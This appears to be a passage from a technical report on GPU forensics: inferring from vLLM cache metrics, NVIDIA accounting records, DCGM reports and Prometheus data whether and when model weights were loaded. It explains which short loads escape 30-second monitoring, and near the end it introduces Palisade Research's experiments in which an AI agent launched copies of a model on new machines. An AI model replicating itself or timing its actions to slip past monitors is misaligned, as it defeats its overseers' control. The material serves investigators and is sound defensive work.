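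The useful metric is vllm:cache_config_info. *Support vllm:cache_config_info* (markmc, 2025), which brought the metric to the current version of the engine, explains that its value is always 1 and that its labels hold the information. The labels include the block size, the number of blocks, the cache's data type and the fraction. Because these settings don't change while the server runs, one saved sample is enough.

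With the number of blocks, an investigator can turn vLLM's subtraction around:

weights = fraction × card memory − overhead − blocks × tokens per block × cache bytes per token

Take Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. It has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. With a 16-bit cache, the same arithmetic as for Qwen3.6-27B gives, for every token,

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

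Suppose a saved sample from an 80 GiB card shows a fraction of 0.9 and 28,160 blocks of 16 tokens, and that overhead was 2 GiB. Then:

- budget: 0.9 × 80 GiB = 72 GiB
- cache capacity: 28,160 × 16 = 450,560 tokens
- cache memory: 450,560 × 128 KiB = 55 GiB
- weights: 72 − 2 − 55 = 15 GiB

Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion parameters, which take 15.0 GiB at 16 bits, so the sample is consistent with a 16-bit copy. An 8-bit copy would have left room for another 7.5 GiB of cache, or 3,840 more blocks. The block count can therefore distinguish between precisions that result in the same total memory use.

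Overhead is the least certain part of this sum. In the forum thread *How does CUDA graph memory scale in vLLM*, the developer of a memory calculator says the tool adds a flat 1.5 to 2 GB. The forum's bot replied that a flat rate is wrong, because CUDA graphs, the recorded GPU operations that vLLM keeps for replay, can take from a few hundred megabytes to several gigabytes. The Gemma figures leave at most about 1.5 GiB for overhead on the larger card, with CUDA graphs turned off. The software version also matters, since vLLM 0.20.0 changed how the program accounts for CUDA graph memory at start-up, according to its release notes. An error of 1 GiB in the overhead causes an equal error in the weights, which is about half a billion parameters at 16 bits or two billion at 4 bits.

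The investigator also needs to check the card's capacity, because the metric doesn't include it and the advertised figure is rounded. The crashed server's card, sold as 32 GB, had 31.36 GiB. If a monitor recorded how much memory the vLLM process held once it was running, the investigator can use that figure in place of "fraction × card memory" and avoid both uncertainties.

Recent versions of vLLM leave the fraction empty unless the operator sets it. vLLM exports the cache settings as they stand, so the label for an unset fraction will probably read "None". The investigator can work out which default applied from another label, which shows whether the newer allocation method was on.

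The investigator can avoid estimating the overhead by loading the suspect checkpoint in a test, with the same vLLM version and settings, and comparing the two block counts. In this example each block takes 2 MiB, so a difference of 512 blocks leaves 1 GiB unaccounted for.

### Testing a named model

The formula needs the cache size per token, which comes from the design of the suspected model. The sum can therefore test whether a sample is consistent with Llama 3.1 8B, but it can't take a sample from an unknown model and produce a name. Using the same 28,160 blocks, other suspects give different answers:

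| Suspected model and cache | Cache per token (KiB) | Cache memory (GiB) | Left for weights (GiB) | 16-bit weights (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit cache | 128 | 55 | 15 | 15.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 16-bit cache | 128 | 55 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 64 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit cache | 320 | 137.5 | none | 131 |

The test clearly rules out the 70-billion-parameter model at any weight precision, because its cache alone would exceed the card's memory. It also rules out the 8B model with an 8-bit cache. It is much weaker at ruling out Mistral 7B, which has the same cache dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B and differs by only 1.5 GiB in the size of its weights. If the overhead was 3.5 GiB rather than 2 GiB, Mistral would match the evidence and Llama would not. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B would give the same result as the original.

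An investigator can sometimes calculate the cache size per token from the records. NCHC, Taiwan's national supercomputing center, had a public metrics page for a server labeled Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier that Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The page lists 2,654 GPU blocks of 16 tokens and a GPU memory fraction of 0.7. It also lists 4 GiB of swap space in ordinary memory, divided into 2,048 blocks. Each block is therefore 2 MiB, or 128 KiB per token, without any assumption about the model. An investigator can do a similar calculation from the start-up log by dividing the cache memory by the number of tokens.

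At 128 KiB per token, NCHC's GPU cache took 5.2 GiB. Adding 15 GiB of weights and 2 GiB of overhead gives a budget of about 22.2 GiB. That budget was 0.7 of the card's memory, so the card must have had nearly 32 GiB. The page doesn't identify the card, but 32 GB is a common size, so the model name is at least plausible. The operator can choose the model name in vLLM's metrics, but the number of cache blocks normally comes from measured memory, so an investigator who knows the card can use the block count to check the name.

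The same page shows zero prompt tokens and zero generated tokens. vLLM had loaded a model and finished its trial run, but it had not processed any user prompts since it started. vLLM's metrics also include a count of successful requests. While a server is busy, the log adds lines like the one in the forum thread *V1 GPU not free gpu memory*, which shows one request running, 255 tokens generated per second and 99.3% of the cache occupied. These figures measure how the server was used and add no evidence about model size, but a monitoring system that saved the cache settings may well have saved the counters too.

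According to vLLM's current documentation, multiplying the number of blocks by the block size can give the wrong cache capacity for hybrid models such as Qwen3.6-27B. A newer field, kv_cache_size_tokens, gives the capacity directly, and the investigator should use it where it exists. If the operator split the attention heads across two cards, each card stores half the cache for every token, so a calculation for one card of the Llama example would use 64 KiB per token. Operators can also leave some of the weights in ordinary memory. Older versions of vLLM record this in a label called cpu_offload_gb, and if its value is above zero, the calculation will underestimate the model's size.

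### Other hardware and other serving programs

Versions of vLLM for other chips don't all follow the formula. In the Gaudi log, the fraction was 0.5, but vLLM applied it to the 79.16 GiB still free after loading, then set part of the result aside for recorded operations. Applying 0.5 to the whole device would give 23.6 GiB for weights and overhead, but the log shows 15.46 GiB. The version for Amazon's Trainium chips limits the cache to 30% of the budget by default, according to AWS's *determine_available_memory design*. Any model that takes less than 70% of the budget therefore gets the same amount of cache, so an analyst can calculate the cache size per token from the number of blocks, but not the size of the weights.

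TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, also allocates its cache in advance and can set its size by token count. A user's log in the NVIDIA forum thread *TensorRT-LLM PyTorch Memory Fraction Automatically Limited to 0.14 Despite KV Cache* shows 11.20 GiB allocated for 244,576 tokens on a machine with 119.70 GiB of memory. That works out at 48 KiB per token. Even a figure this precise would fit more than one model design, such as 24 layers with 8 heads of 64 numbers at 16 bits, or 48 layers with 4 heads of 128 numbers at 8 bits.

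llama.cpp and Ollama, a popular program that shares much of its code, normally size the cache from the context length, the longest text the model is set up to handle, and not from a fraction of the card. With a context of 8,192 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B needs 1 GiB of cache, so a 16-bit copy should settle at around 17 GiB on a 24 GB card or an 80 GB one. The formula for a simple script works here, except that the full cache is present from the start. The difference also affects which models will run at all. In *torch.OutOfMemoryError*, a vLLM forum user couldn't start a model that had worked in Ollama, although the two programs may not have loaded the same file, since Ollama often supplies a 4-bit copy by default. When the user checked nvidia-smi after the failure, it showed only about 1 GB in use, because vLLM had already exited.

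## What the NVIDIA driver remembers after a process has ended

Once a process has exited, nvidia-smi no longer lists it. If nobody was saving readings, the best remaining evidence of a past load is usually the per-process summary that the driver keeps in accounting mode. NVIDIA added this mode to nvidia-smi with CUDA 5.5 in 2013, so missing records are rarely due to the card's age.

### The fields of an accounting record

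NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_v2_t*, the reference page for the newest version of the record, defines these fields:

- process ID: the number the operating system gave the process
- start time: a timestamp from the machine's own clock, in microseconds
- running time: how long the process's compute context was active, in milliseconds
- maximum memory: the most GPU memory the process ever had allocated, in bytes
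- kernel share: the percentage of the process's lifetime in which at least one kernel was running
- memory share: the percentage of its lifetime in which something was reading or writing GPU memory

The running time stays at zero until the process ends. The end time is then the start time plus the running time, according to NVIDIA's *dcgmDevicePidAccountingStats_v1 Struct Reference*. According to the same reference, an active context was not necessarily in use. The record has no program name, user account or file path. To find out who ran the process, an investigator has to match its process ID and start time to another source, such as the scheduler's job list or a Linux audit log.

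Maximum memory is the most valuable field because it has no sampling gaps. A low maximum can rule out a full-size checkpoint even if nobody took continuous readings. The maximum probably misses the same memory as the per-process figure in nvidia-smi, since NVIDIA makes one depend on the other. It could therefore be too low when a process uses managed memory.

### Two invented records

The two records below are invented, and both come from the same 80 GiB card.

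| Field | Four-minute process | Two-hour process |
|---|---|---|
| Process ID | 41207 | 41388 |
| Start time | 02:10:05 | 02:31:40 |
| Running time | 4 minutes | 2 hours |
| Maximum memory | 52 GiB | 52 GiB |
| Kernel share | 0% | 38% |
| Memory share | 1% | 33% |

A maximum of 52 GiB could come from a simple script that loaded a 16-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B, or from a vLLM server running a much smaller model with a memory fraction of 0.65. The accounting record doesn't show which one ran, because it keeps only peak memory use.

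The record of the four-minute process supports a load with almost no computing. The kernel share is recorded as a whole number, here 0%, so kernels ran for less than 1% of four minutes, or 2.4 seconds. Kabakibo and colleagues' timings imply that vLLM's trial computations take between 1.3 and 3 seconds in total, so a completed vLLM start-up would probably show about 1%. The record better fits a script that loaded the weights and then crashed or waited for a prompt that never came, or a program that reserved 52 GiB and put nothing in it. The process could also have answered a prompt, since a reply of a few words could take less than 2.4 seconds.

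In the two-hour process, kernels ran for 38% of 7,200 seconds, or about 46 minutes. Loading alone would not take that much computing, so if the weights were there, the process very likely used them. The record can't show that it used them to answer prompts. Ordinary training is less likely, because it usually takes several times as much memory as the weights. The maximum memory use also limits how much text a simple script could have handled at once. With 51.8 GiB of weights, less than 1 GiB was left for the KV cache, enough for fewer than 16,000 tokens. If a witness claims that the model read a 100,000-token document in one go, either the witness is wrong or the process was not running a 16-bit copy in a simple script.

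Averages over a process's whole lifetime hide short bursts. A server that stayed up for 30 days and answered requests for one hour had a kernel share of 0.14%, which would appear as 0%. The newer record, which NVIDIA's *Change Log* dates to version 610 of the NVML library, allows a more precise average because it adds a count of samples and the sum of their utilization in hundredths of a percent. If the four-minute process had 1,200 samples and a sum of 40,000, its average was 0.33%, or 0.8 seconds of computing. This assumes evenly spaced samples, which an investigator should check on a test machine.

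The percentages are less reliable when several processes share a card. One user of NVIDIA's developer forum found in testing that other processes affected a process's accounted utilization "a lot", and asked whether to trust the figure. Two more people asked the same question in the thread, *How nvmlReturmlDeviceGetAccountingStats figure out gpuUtilization if more than one processes run*, which has no answer from NVIDIA. The start and running times show whether processes overlapped. The invented four-minute process ended more than 17 minutes before the next one started, so neither should have affected the other's figures.

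### Why the records are often missing

Accounting mode is off by default, and on many Linux servers it doesn't stay on once enabled. According to NVIDIA's *Data Persistence*, the setting lasts only while the driver has the GPU initialized, but the accounting records last until the driver unloads, usually at the next reboot. GPU resets and driver installations can clear the records sooner.

NVIDIA's *Overview* of driver behavior explains that on a Linux server with no display, the driver initializes the GPU when a program starts to use it and shuts it down when the last program exits. An administrator could therefore turn accounting on and log out, and the shutdown would turn it off again before the first job starts. Persistence mode prevents this by keeping the GPU initialized when no program is using it. Its modern form is a small background program that only holds the GPU's device files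 open. NVIDIA ships this program with the Linux driver but can't guarantee that it will be running, according to NVIDIA's *Persistence Daemon*. The older form, a driver setting, resets to "disabled" after every reboot. Windows keeps the driver loaded from start-up to shutdown, so the problem mostly doesn't arise there.

A reading of "disabled" today is therefore weak evidence that accounting mode was off last week. The driver may still hold old records, but its query functions return an error while the mode is off. NVIDIA doesn't document whether turning the mode back on makes those records readable. An investigator should test this on a spare machine with the same driver before changing anything on the original machine.

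The driver keeps the records in a circular buffer, so once the buffer is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. nvidia-smi shows how many records the buffer can hold. On the university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored, users submitted a little over two jobs per GPU per day. If each job ran one process on one GPU, a 1,000-record buffer would take more than a year to fill, and a reboot would almost certainly come first. A machine that starts a new process for every small task could fill the same buffer in a day.

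Operating systems also reuse process IDs. If two processes had the same ID, the NVIDIA driver reports only the one that ended last. The earlier process could be the one that loaded the weights, and the output would not show that its record had been left out.

Accounting is disabled, and can't be enabled, on a card with MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) turned on. MIG splits one card into several partitions, each with its own share of memory and processors. The ordinary accounting query also fails on virtual-GPU hosts, which share a card among several virtual machines. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2024) lists a separate function that reads accounting figures for one virtual GPU, so an investigator should try that before giving up. NVIDIA (2026) lists an open issue in which nvidia-smi wrongly reports a maximum memory of 0 MiB for some accounted processes, so a zero on those systems doesn't show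 that a process used no GPU memory.

An empty list is useful evidence only if accounting was on for the whole period, the driver didn't reload, and no administrator cleared the records. If the list is much shorter than the buffer allows, such as 40 records in a buffer that holds 1,000, the driver probably hasn't overwritten any.

### The job report from DCGM

DCGM can also collect figures for individual processes. Someone must set up a watch before the process runs, and that person chooses how long to keep the data and how many samples. NVIDIA's *Process Statistics* notes that collecting these figures requires accounting mode, and implies that DCGM turns the mode on itself if its service runs with administrator rights. Accounting records may therefore exist on a machine whose owner never knowingly enabled them.

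DCGM's job report is more likely to survive because it can end up as a file. A scheduler such as SLURM can run one script just before each job and another just after it. The first tells DCGM to start recording under the job's number, and the second stops the recording and saves the report. NVIDIA published an example from April 2019, for a job on eight GPUs:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Total execution time | 2,938.68 seconds |
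| Processes | 8 |
| Maximum GPU memory used | 16,467,886,080 bytes |
| Energy consumed | 4,088,486 joules |

The summary's memory figure of about 15.3 GiB must be the highest for any one card rather than a total, because the detailed report gives exactly the same number for the first GPU alone. NVIDIA describes the summary as covering all the GPUs, so a reader could mistake the figure for a total. If all eight cards held that much, the job used about 123 GiB, and that reader would underestimate the memory used by a split model by a factor of eight.

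The energy figure helps show whether the cards did any work. Dividing it by the job's duration gives an average of 1,391 watts, or 174 watts per card. The first card's lowest reading was 41.6 watts. Eight cards at that level for the whole job would have used about 0.98 million joules, a quarter of the actual total. The cards were clearly computing for much of the time, which is consistent with the first card's average utilization of 59%.

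The detailed report also contains clues to the kind of work. The first card received an average of 1,084 megabytes over the PCIe bus, presumably per second, or roughly 3.2 terabytes over the whole job. That is nearly 200 times the card's peak memory use. A model loaded once and then prompted needs one large transfer and very little afterwards, since prompts are only text. This job looks much more like training on a large dataset, or a program that kept fetching data from host memory. But the report doesn't identify a model, and a chatbot with most of its weights in host memory could produce similar traffic.

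Recording runs from the start command to the stop command, so idle time at either end lowers the averages. NVIDIA's example script writes the report to the job's working directory under the user's account, so the user can edit or delete it. NVIDIA mentions a system directory as an alternative. Work that bypassed the scheduler has no job report.

### Errors, events and running time

Three smaller traces can support a timeline, though none of them records memory use.

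On Linux, the driver writes a numbered code called an Xid to the system log when it detects certain GPU errors. The message usually gives the time and the card, and often the process ID. If a process crashed with such an error, the entry can show that the process was using that card at that time. The entry can survive a reboot if the machine saves its system log to disk. A successful load produces no Xid, so the absence of Xid messages is not evidence that nothing ran. nvidia-smi also prints these errors when left running in a loop, so a saved terminal session may contain them.

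Besides the driver's event log, nvidia-smi can read hardware error reports in the standard CPER format, which also go back only to when the driver loaded. NVIDIA's *Change Log* lists the library functions for CPER as added in version 610, so many older machines won't have them. Programs can also register with the driver for event notifications, but NVIDIA's *Event Handling Methods* states that this doesn't record events from before registration. These logs are mainly useful for dating faults and resets, which may explain why accounting records stop at a certain time.

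The last trace is on the card itself. Some cards store the total time the GPU has had its driver loaded, which nvidia-smi lists as "Time Run". This total stays on the board through reboots and should move with the card to another machine. Comparing two readings can test a claim that a card was out of use. Suppose an inventory recorded 4,000,000 seconds on March 1 and an investigator reads 4,180,000 on April 1. The driver was loaded for 50 hours in between, which contradicts an owner who claims that the card was in storage throughout March. The increase doesn't show that anyone ran a model, because with persistence mode on, the total rises even when the card is idle.

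### What to read before a reboot

An investigator who reaches a machine while it is still running should leave its processes alone at first, and avoid GPU resets, driver updates and any change to accounting mode. On a server without persistence mode, the GPU's state can disappear when the last program using it exits. Running nvidia-smi in a loop should keep the GPU initialized without changing any settings, and it also produces a log. The log should go to a new file, because NVIDIA warns that the tool overwrites an existing one, and preferably to separate storage.

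The rest of the order depends on how soon each record could disappear:

1. **Running processes.** Save the full nvidia-smi query for every card, along with the serving program's metrics page and any start-up log still on the screen. Then list the processes that have each card's device file open, because the process list in nvidia-smi can be incomplete. In the forum thread *Provide solution for "GPU MEM used by PID but no GPU LOAD*, an operator found 5,930 MiB in use on a card with 0% load and no listed process. The Linux tool fuser showed three Python processes, each under a different user, with that card's device file open. It didn't show how much memory each one held.

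2. **Accounting records.** Save the list, the buffer size and the current setting for every card. A process that is still running will have a running time of zero, so its record needs a second reading after it ends.

3. **DCGM data.** Export the process and job statistics before anyone restarts the service, since DCGM may discard them when they reach their age limit.

4. **Driver and system logs.** Save the event log and the CPER records, then copy the system log. Some machines keep the system log only in memory and lose it when they restart.

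5. **Saved reports and on-board figures.** Job reports on disk and the card's running time should survive an ordinary reboot, so they can wait until last. Note the card's serial number next to the running time, because the numbers that nvidia-smi gives the cards can change when the machine restarts.

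## What a monitored cluster keeps: DCGM exporter and Prometheus at default settings

Much of the NVIDIA driver's information about past processes is lost at the next reboot. A monitoring database usually runs on a separate machine, so its readings survive a GPU server's reboot. On a large cluster, it may hold the only record of what the GPUs were doing last week.

In a common setup, DCGM reads the counters on each GPU server, and DCGM Exporter, a small program on the same server, puts the latest readings on a web page. Prometheus, an open-source database for measurements, fetches (or "scrapes") that page at regular intervals and stores the values with timestamps. By default, the exporter collects new readings from DCGM every 30 seconds (NVIDIA, *Install DCGM Exporter*), and Prometheus deletes stored values after 15 days (Prometheus, *Storage*).

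Prometheus keeps a lasting record of the readings, but DCGM and the exporter do not. The exporter writes no readings to disk. DCGM holds recent samples in the server's memory and loses them when its service exits, as NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches* explains. If Prometheus is down for an hour, it can't collect that hour's readings afterwards, because the exporter's page shows only the latest ones.

### The default counters

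The exporter publishes 25 numeric readings for each GPU unless someone changes the list, which appears in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*. Many of them concern clock speeds, temperatures and hardware faults. These are the most useful for deciding whether someone loaded a model:

| Reading | Name in the database | What one stored value covers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory used | DCGM_FI_DEV_FB_USED | the moment of the reading |
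| GPU utilization | DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_UTIL | at most the last second |
| Power | DCGM_FI_DEV_POWER_USAGE | the moment of the reading, or a short period before it |
| Tensor core activity | DCGM_FI_PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE | average over an interval |
| GPU memory activity | DCGM_FI_PROF_DRAM_ACTIVE | average over an interval |
| Data received over PCIe | DCGM_FI_PROF_PCIE_RX_BYTES | average rate over an interval |
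| Energy | DCGM_FI_DEV_TOTAL_ENERGY_CONSUMPTION | total since the driver last loaded |

An older NVIDIA guide, *DCGM Exporter*, includes real readings from an A100. The card was using 4,845 MiB of memory and drawing 410 watts. Its tensor cores were active 93% of the time, and it was receiving 98 megabytes a second over the PCIe bus. These readings are consistent with either a small language model under heavy load or a health check, since a load-testing program that NVIDIA supplies with DCGM pushed tensor activity to about 93% in another NVIDIA example.

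Clusters differ in what they collect. Compared with NVIDIA's default list, the sample configuration in Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* leaves out the energy counter and GPU memory activity and adds SM activity. The exporter skips the averaged activity counters on GPUs that don't support them. An investigator should therefore start by listing which series the database has for the card and dates in question.

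### Devices, pods and processes

Each of the 25 readings describes a GPU. The labels on each stored value give the GPU's number, its unique ID, its position on the PCIe bus and its model name, and usually the server's name. No label gives a process ID, a program name or a user account. An investigator needs another source, such as accounting mode, to determine how much of a GPU's memory each process used.

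The exporter can also attach labels that identify the job. Many clusters run Kubernetes, software that places programs on servers in units called pods, where the exporter can add the names of the pod, its container and its namespace (a named division of the cluster). NVIDIA's installation package for Kubernetes turns these labels on, but the exporter's own default is off, so a cluster set up by hand may lack them. On research clusters, the exporter can add a job number if the scheduler writes files showing which job has which GPU.

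Pod labels come from Kubernetes's list of the GPUs it has assigned. They show which pod had the card, so a program started outside Kubernetes on an assigned card would probably appear under that pod's name. If a card with no pod label shows memory use while the other busy cards on the cluster have labels, it deserves a closer look. The lookup may have failed, or someone may have used the card without going through Kubernetes.

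Two other fields in the default list can help establish a timeline. The exporter labels its readings with the driver version, so a change in that label shows when the driver was updated. An update may explain why the accounting records restart from empty. The list also includes the Xid error code, so Prometheus may still have evidence of a crash that is no longer in the server's own log.

### What a reading every 30 seconds misses

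A memory reading shows only what the card held when DCGM took it. If the weights stay on the card for *d* seconds, and *d* is less than 30, the chance that a reading falls within that time is

*d* ÷ 30

assuming that the load began at a random point between readings. Weights that stay for 30 seconds or more must appear in at least one reading, as long as the series has no gaps. The durations below come from cases already described, except the second, which is an illustration.

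| Event | Duration (seconds) | Chance of at least one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a 16-billion-parameter model from host memory | 5 | 17% |
| A script that loads a small model, answers once and exits | 10 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B in vLLM, between loading the weights and reporting the cache size | 16 | 53% |
| Loading Qwen3-30B-A3B, including disk reads | 58 | 100% |

In the Gemma case, the chance of getting a reading before vLLM reserved the rest of the card's memory was close to 50%. Readings that show the card as full are easy to get afterward, because the memory stays reserved as long as the server runs.

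If someone runs the 10-second script five times at unrelated moments, the chance that at least one run coincides with a reading rises to 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. If the script instead starts automatically once a minute, each run begins at the same point between readings, because 60 seconds is a multiple of the 30-second interval. Prometheus could then record nearly all of the runs or none of them.

The same arithmetic applies to an empty record. Suppose a witness says the model was on the card for 10 seconds, but no reading shows it. A run that short would fall between readings two times out of three, so the empty record multiplies the odds that the account is true by only 2/3. For a 25-second run, the factor is 1/6. A two-minute run should have appeared in four readings, so if the series has no gaps and never shows the model, it contradicts the account.

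The number of consecutive readings that show the memory in use gives a minimum and maximum for how long it was in use. Eight such readings mean it was in use for between three and a half and four and a half minutes. If there is only one, the time could be anything from an instant to just under a minute.

The 30 in these sums is the number of seconds between readings stored in the database. If Prometheus scrapes the page once a minute, it stores only every other reading, and the divisor becomes 60. The recorded time may also be up to 30 seconds late. The values in NVIDIA's sample output have no timestamps, so Prometheus normally records when it fetched the page rather than when DCGM took the reading. An investigator who compares the series with a login record or a program's log should allow for this delay.

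According to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, GPU utilization is the same figure as in nvidia-smi, where the sample period is at most one second. With one reading every 30 seconds, the stored series covers no more than about 3% of the time. A server could answer a short prompt every few minutes for a day and have a utilization series made up almost entirely of zeros.

The default power reading appears to be an average over some short period, because NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists instantaneous power as a separate field outside the default set. NVIDIA doesn't give the length of that period.

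NVIDIA treats the default collection rate as too slow for detailed measurement. Its *Collecting GPU Telemetry*, a guide to benchmarking language models, sets the exporter to collect every 33 milliseconds, about 900 times as often as the default. An administrator who followed that guide on a production server would have left a far better record than usual, so it is worth asking whether anyone did.

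### Counters that average over the interval

Because tensor activity, GPU memory activity and the PCIe rates are averages, a short burst between two readings can still show up in the next one. If the tensor cores are 60% active for 10 seconds and idle for the next 20, the 30-second average is 20%. A burst that crosses the boundary between two intervals is split between both readings.

Multiplying the PCIe receive rate by time works with 30-second readings too. Suppose that two consecutive readings are 0.62 and 1.25 gigabytes per second, and the readings on either side are close to zero. Then the card received

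(0.62 × 30) + (1.25 × 30) = 56.1 GB,

which is consistent with one copy of the 55.6 GB checkpoint of Qwen3.6-27B plus packet headers. The unit is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's guide to these counters defines the value as bytes per second, but its field catalogue calls it a number of bytes, and Google Cloud's configuration describes it as a total. Someone who took each reading as a total would put the transfer at less than 2 GB.

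*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at RWTH Aachen University that compared the two kinds of counter. A 46-second workload started and finished between two nvidia-smi readings taken 90 seconds apart. The ordinary PCIe columns showed zeros, apart from a single 1 for data sent. The columns that nvidia-smi calculated from continuously running counters showed 13 for data sent and 22 for data received, but these figures appeared one line late, which shifted the transfer by 90 seconds. The test used a newer NVIDIA interface instead of the exporter, but it shows why an investigator should prefer averaged counters for short events and allow for a timing error of one interval.

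This advantage depends on each average covering the whole 30 seconds since the previous one. The averages probably do when the exporter runs its own copy of DCGM, as it does by default, though NVIDIA doesn't say so explicitly. An exporter can also connect to a separate DCGM service, as in Google Cloud's example, which other programs may also use. DCGM then collects each counter at the fastest rate any program has requested. If another program requests tensor activity every second, the exporter's page will probably show the average for only the latest second, and Prometheus will again miss most of what happens. An investigator can check by running a known load for 10 seconds between two readings and seeing whether it appears in the second.

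NVIDIA's developer tools use the same hardware counters as DCGM, and NVIDIA advises administrators to pause DCGM's collection from those counters while the tools run. The pause produces blank values for every GPU that the DCGM service monitors. If tensor activity disappears for an hour while the memory readings continue, somebody may have been measuring a program's performance. DCGM represents some missing values as enormous numbers, such as the memory temperature of 9,223,372,036,854,775,794 degrees in the older guide's sample output.

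### The energy counter

The energy counter records the total energy the card has used since the driver last loaded, so a run that falls entirely between two readings still raises the second one.

Take a card that draws 70 watts when idle and 500 watts during a 10-second run. The run adds

(500 − 70) × 10 = 4,300 joules

to what the idle card would have used. The table shows invented readings for a run that started at 12:00:40 and ended at 12:00:50.

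| Time | Power reading (watts) | Energy counter (joules) | Increase (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | 70 | 1,000,000 | |
| 12:00:30 | 70 | 1,002,100 | 2,100 |
| 12:01:00 | 70 | 1,008,500 | 6,400 |
| 12:01:30 | 70 | 1,010,600 | 2,100 |

Every power reading shows an idle card, but the energy counter's increase triples in the interval that contains the run. The averaged counters could also reveal this run. The energy counter also keeps counting when nobody is collecting data. Wassermann and colleagues used it in their study of power use, calculating average power from the counter's increase between readings.

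The excess energy also gives a minimum duration. If the card's power limit is 700 watts, it can't draw more than 630 watts above idle, so using the extra 4,300 joules took at least 6.8 seconds. The excess energy doesn't give an equally useful maximum, since drawing an extra 143 watts for the full 30 seconds would add the same amount.

Several things can hide the difference or produce one like it:

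- Idle power varies. A card on which a program has created a CUDA context often runs at higher clock speeds and draws more power than an empty one, even if it computes nothing. An extra 20 watts for four minutes adds 4,800 joules, more than the run in the example. The investigator can tell them apart by looking at each interval, because the extra idle power adds 600 joules to each of eight intervals while the run adds 4,300 to one. The clock speeds and temperatures in the default list help explain small changes.
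- A long gap in the readings buries short runs. An idle card uses 252,000 joules in an hour, and 4,300 more is an increase of 1.7%. If the idle power had averaged 71.2 watts and not 70, the total would be the same.
- Other work on the card uses energy as well. On a busy card, a short run can disappear in the normal variation from one interval to the next.
- A driver reload sets the counter back to zero. The database then has no figure for the energy used between the last reading and the reload, although the drop to zero shows that a reload took place.

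Like the other activity readings, the energy counter doesn't show what work the card did, but an increase clearly above idle consumption is enough to contradict a claim that nobody used the card.

The counter's units can also cause trouble. NVIDIA defines it in millijoules, while Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for a cluster setup toolkit, lists it in joules. An idle card's readings show which unit is in use. At 70 watts, the counter rises every 30 seconds by 2.1 million if it is in millijoules, or by 2,100 if it is in joules.

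### Fifteen days, unless someone chose otherwise

It may take weeks to discover that a model was copied, and by then a Prometheus server with default settings has deleted the readings. An administrator can change the retention period and can also set a maximum size for the database. Prometheus then deletes the oldest data when it reaches either limit, so a server set to keep 90 days of data may hold less.

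Some readings slightly outlast the retention limit because Prometheus stores data in blocks and removes a block only when everything in it has expired. With a 15-day limit, a block can cover up to a day and a half, so an investigator who arrives on day 16 should still look. The investigator should first ask the administrator for a snapshot, which is a consistent copy of the database at one moment. A plain copy of the database folder can miss the most recent readings, typically up to two hours' worth.

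Storage is rarely a good reason for deleting GPU readings so soon. Prometheus uses an average of one to two bytes per stored value. At one reading every 30 seconds, a series has 1,051,200 values a year, so the 25 default series need

25 × 1,051,200 × 2 bytes = 52.6 MB

per GPU per year at the higher figure, and half that at the lower one. A year of readings from 1,000 GPUs would take about 53 GB, slightly less than one 16-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B. Collecting every second would raise the figure to about 1.6 GB per GPU per year, which is still small next to the models the cards run.

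Actual storage use is somewhat higher, because the database also needs an index and each new pod label starts a new set of series. The same Prometheus server often stores measurements from every other program on the cluster, and the retention setting applies to all of them. An administrator who keeps only 15 days may be limiting that larger volume, or may never have changed the default. In most cases, keeping GPU readings for a year would require a change in settings rather than new disks.

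Wassermann and colleagues analyzed four weeks of production data from 208 H100 GPUs, a longer record than the default settings keep, with one reading a minute. They don't state in their slides how long RWTH normally keeps such data. They concluded that one-minute readings were good enough for jobs that ran for two hours and were inactive for at most a fifth of that time. Using such a record to identify a load that took less than a minute is much more demanding.

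### Archives that average old readings

Prometheus can also send its readings to a long-term archive, which a cloud provider may run. Amazon CloudWatch and Google Cloud Monitoring publish schedules showing how long they keep measurements at each resolution, and both keep less detail for older data. A provider can change its schedule, so the investigator needs the one that applied when the service stored the readings.

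Lower-resolution data is often averaged, which distorts memory readings in particular because the average can be an amount the card never held for any length of time. If a card held 52 GiB for four minutes and was otherwise empty, a five-minute average that includes all four minutes would be 41.6 GiB, which looks like a 16-bit model with about 22 billion parameters. The hourly average would be 3.5 GiB, which looks like a small program that ran for the whole hour.

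An averaged record can still rule things out. To contribute to an hourly average, the weights of 16-bit Qwen3.6-27B, at 51.8 GiB, must have been on the card for some part of the hour, and the average limits how large a part:

longest possible time = 60 minutes × hourly average ÷ 51.8 GiB

If memory use averaged 3.5 GiB over an hour, a complete copy of the weights was on the card for at most about four minutes of that hour. For an average of 1 GiB, the limit is 70 seconds. Any other data in memory would make the actual time shorter, so the limit holds whatever other programs were doing. Even a year later, these averages would contradict a claim that someone ran the 16-bit model on that card all afternoon.

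Averaging loses less information from the energy counter, because the total keeps rising and the difference between two distant readings still gives the energy used between them. Several hours of work would still show up in the averaged data, though a 10-second run would not. Some archives also store the highest value in each period. For memory use, that maximum preserves most of what an investigator needs, since the hourly maximum in the example would still be 52 GiB.

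## Loaded or answering: the Palisade self-replication experiments

A monitoring database can show that a GPU's memory filled up and that the chip was busy, but those records don't establish whether the model answered anyone. In its self-replication experiments, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, separately counted how often an agent launched a model server on a new machine and how often that server replied to a prompt. With one of the models tested, the agent launched a server in 26 runs, but the server replied in only six.

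### The task and the results

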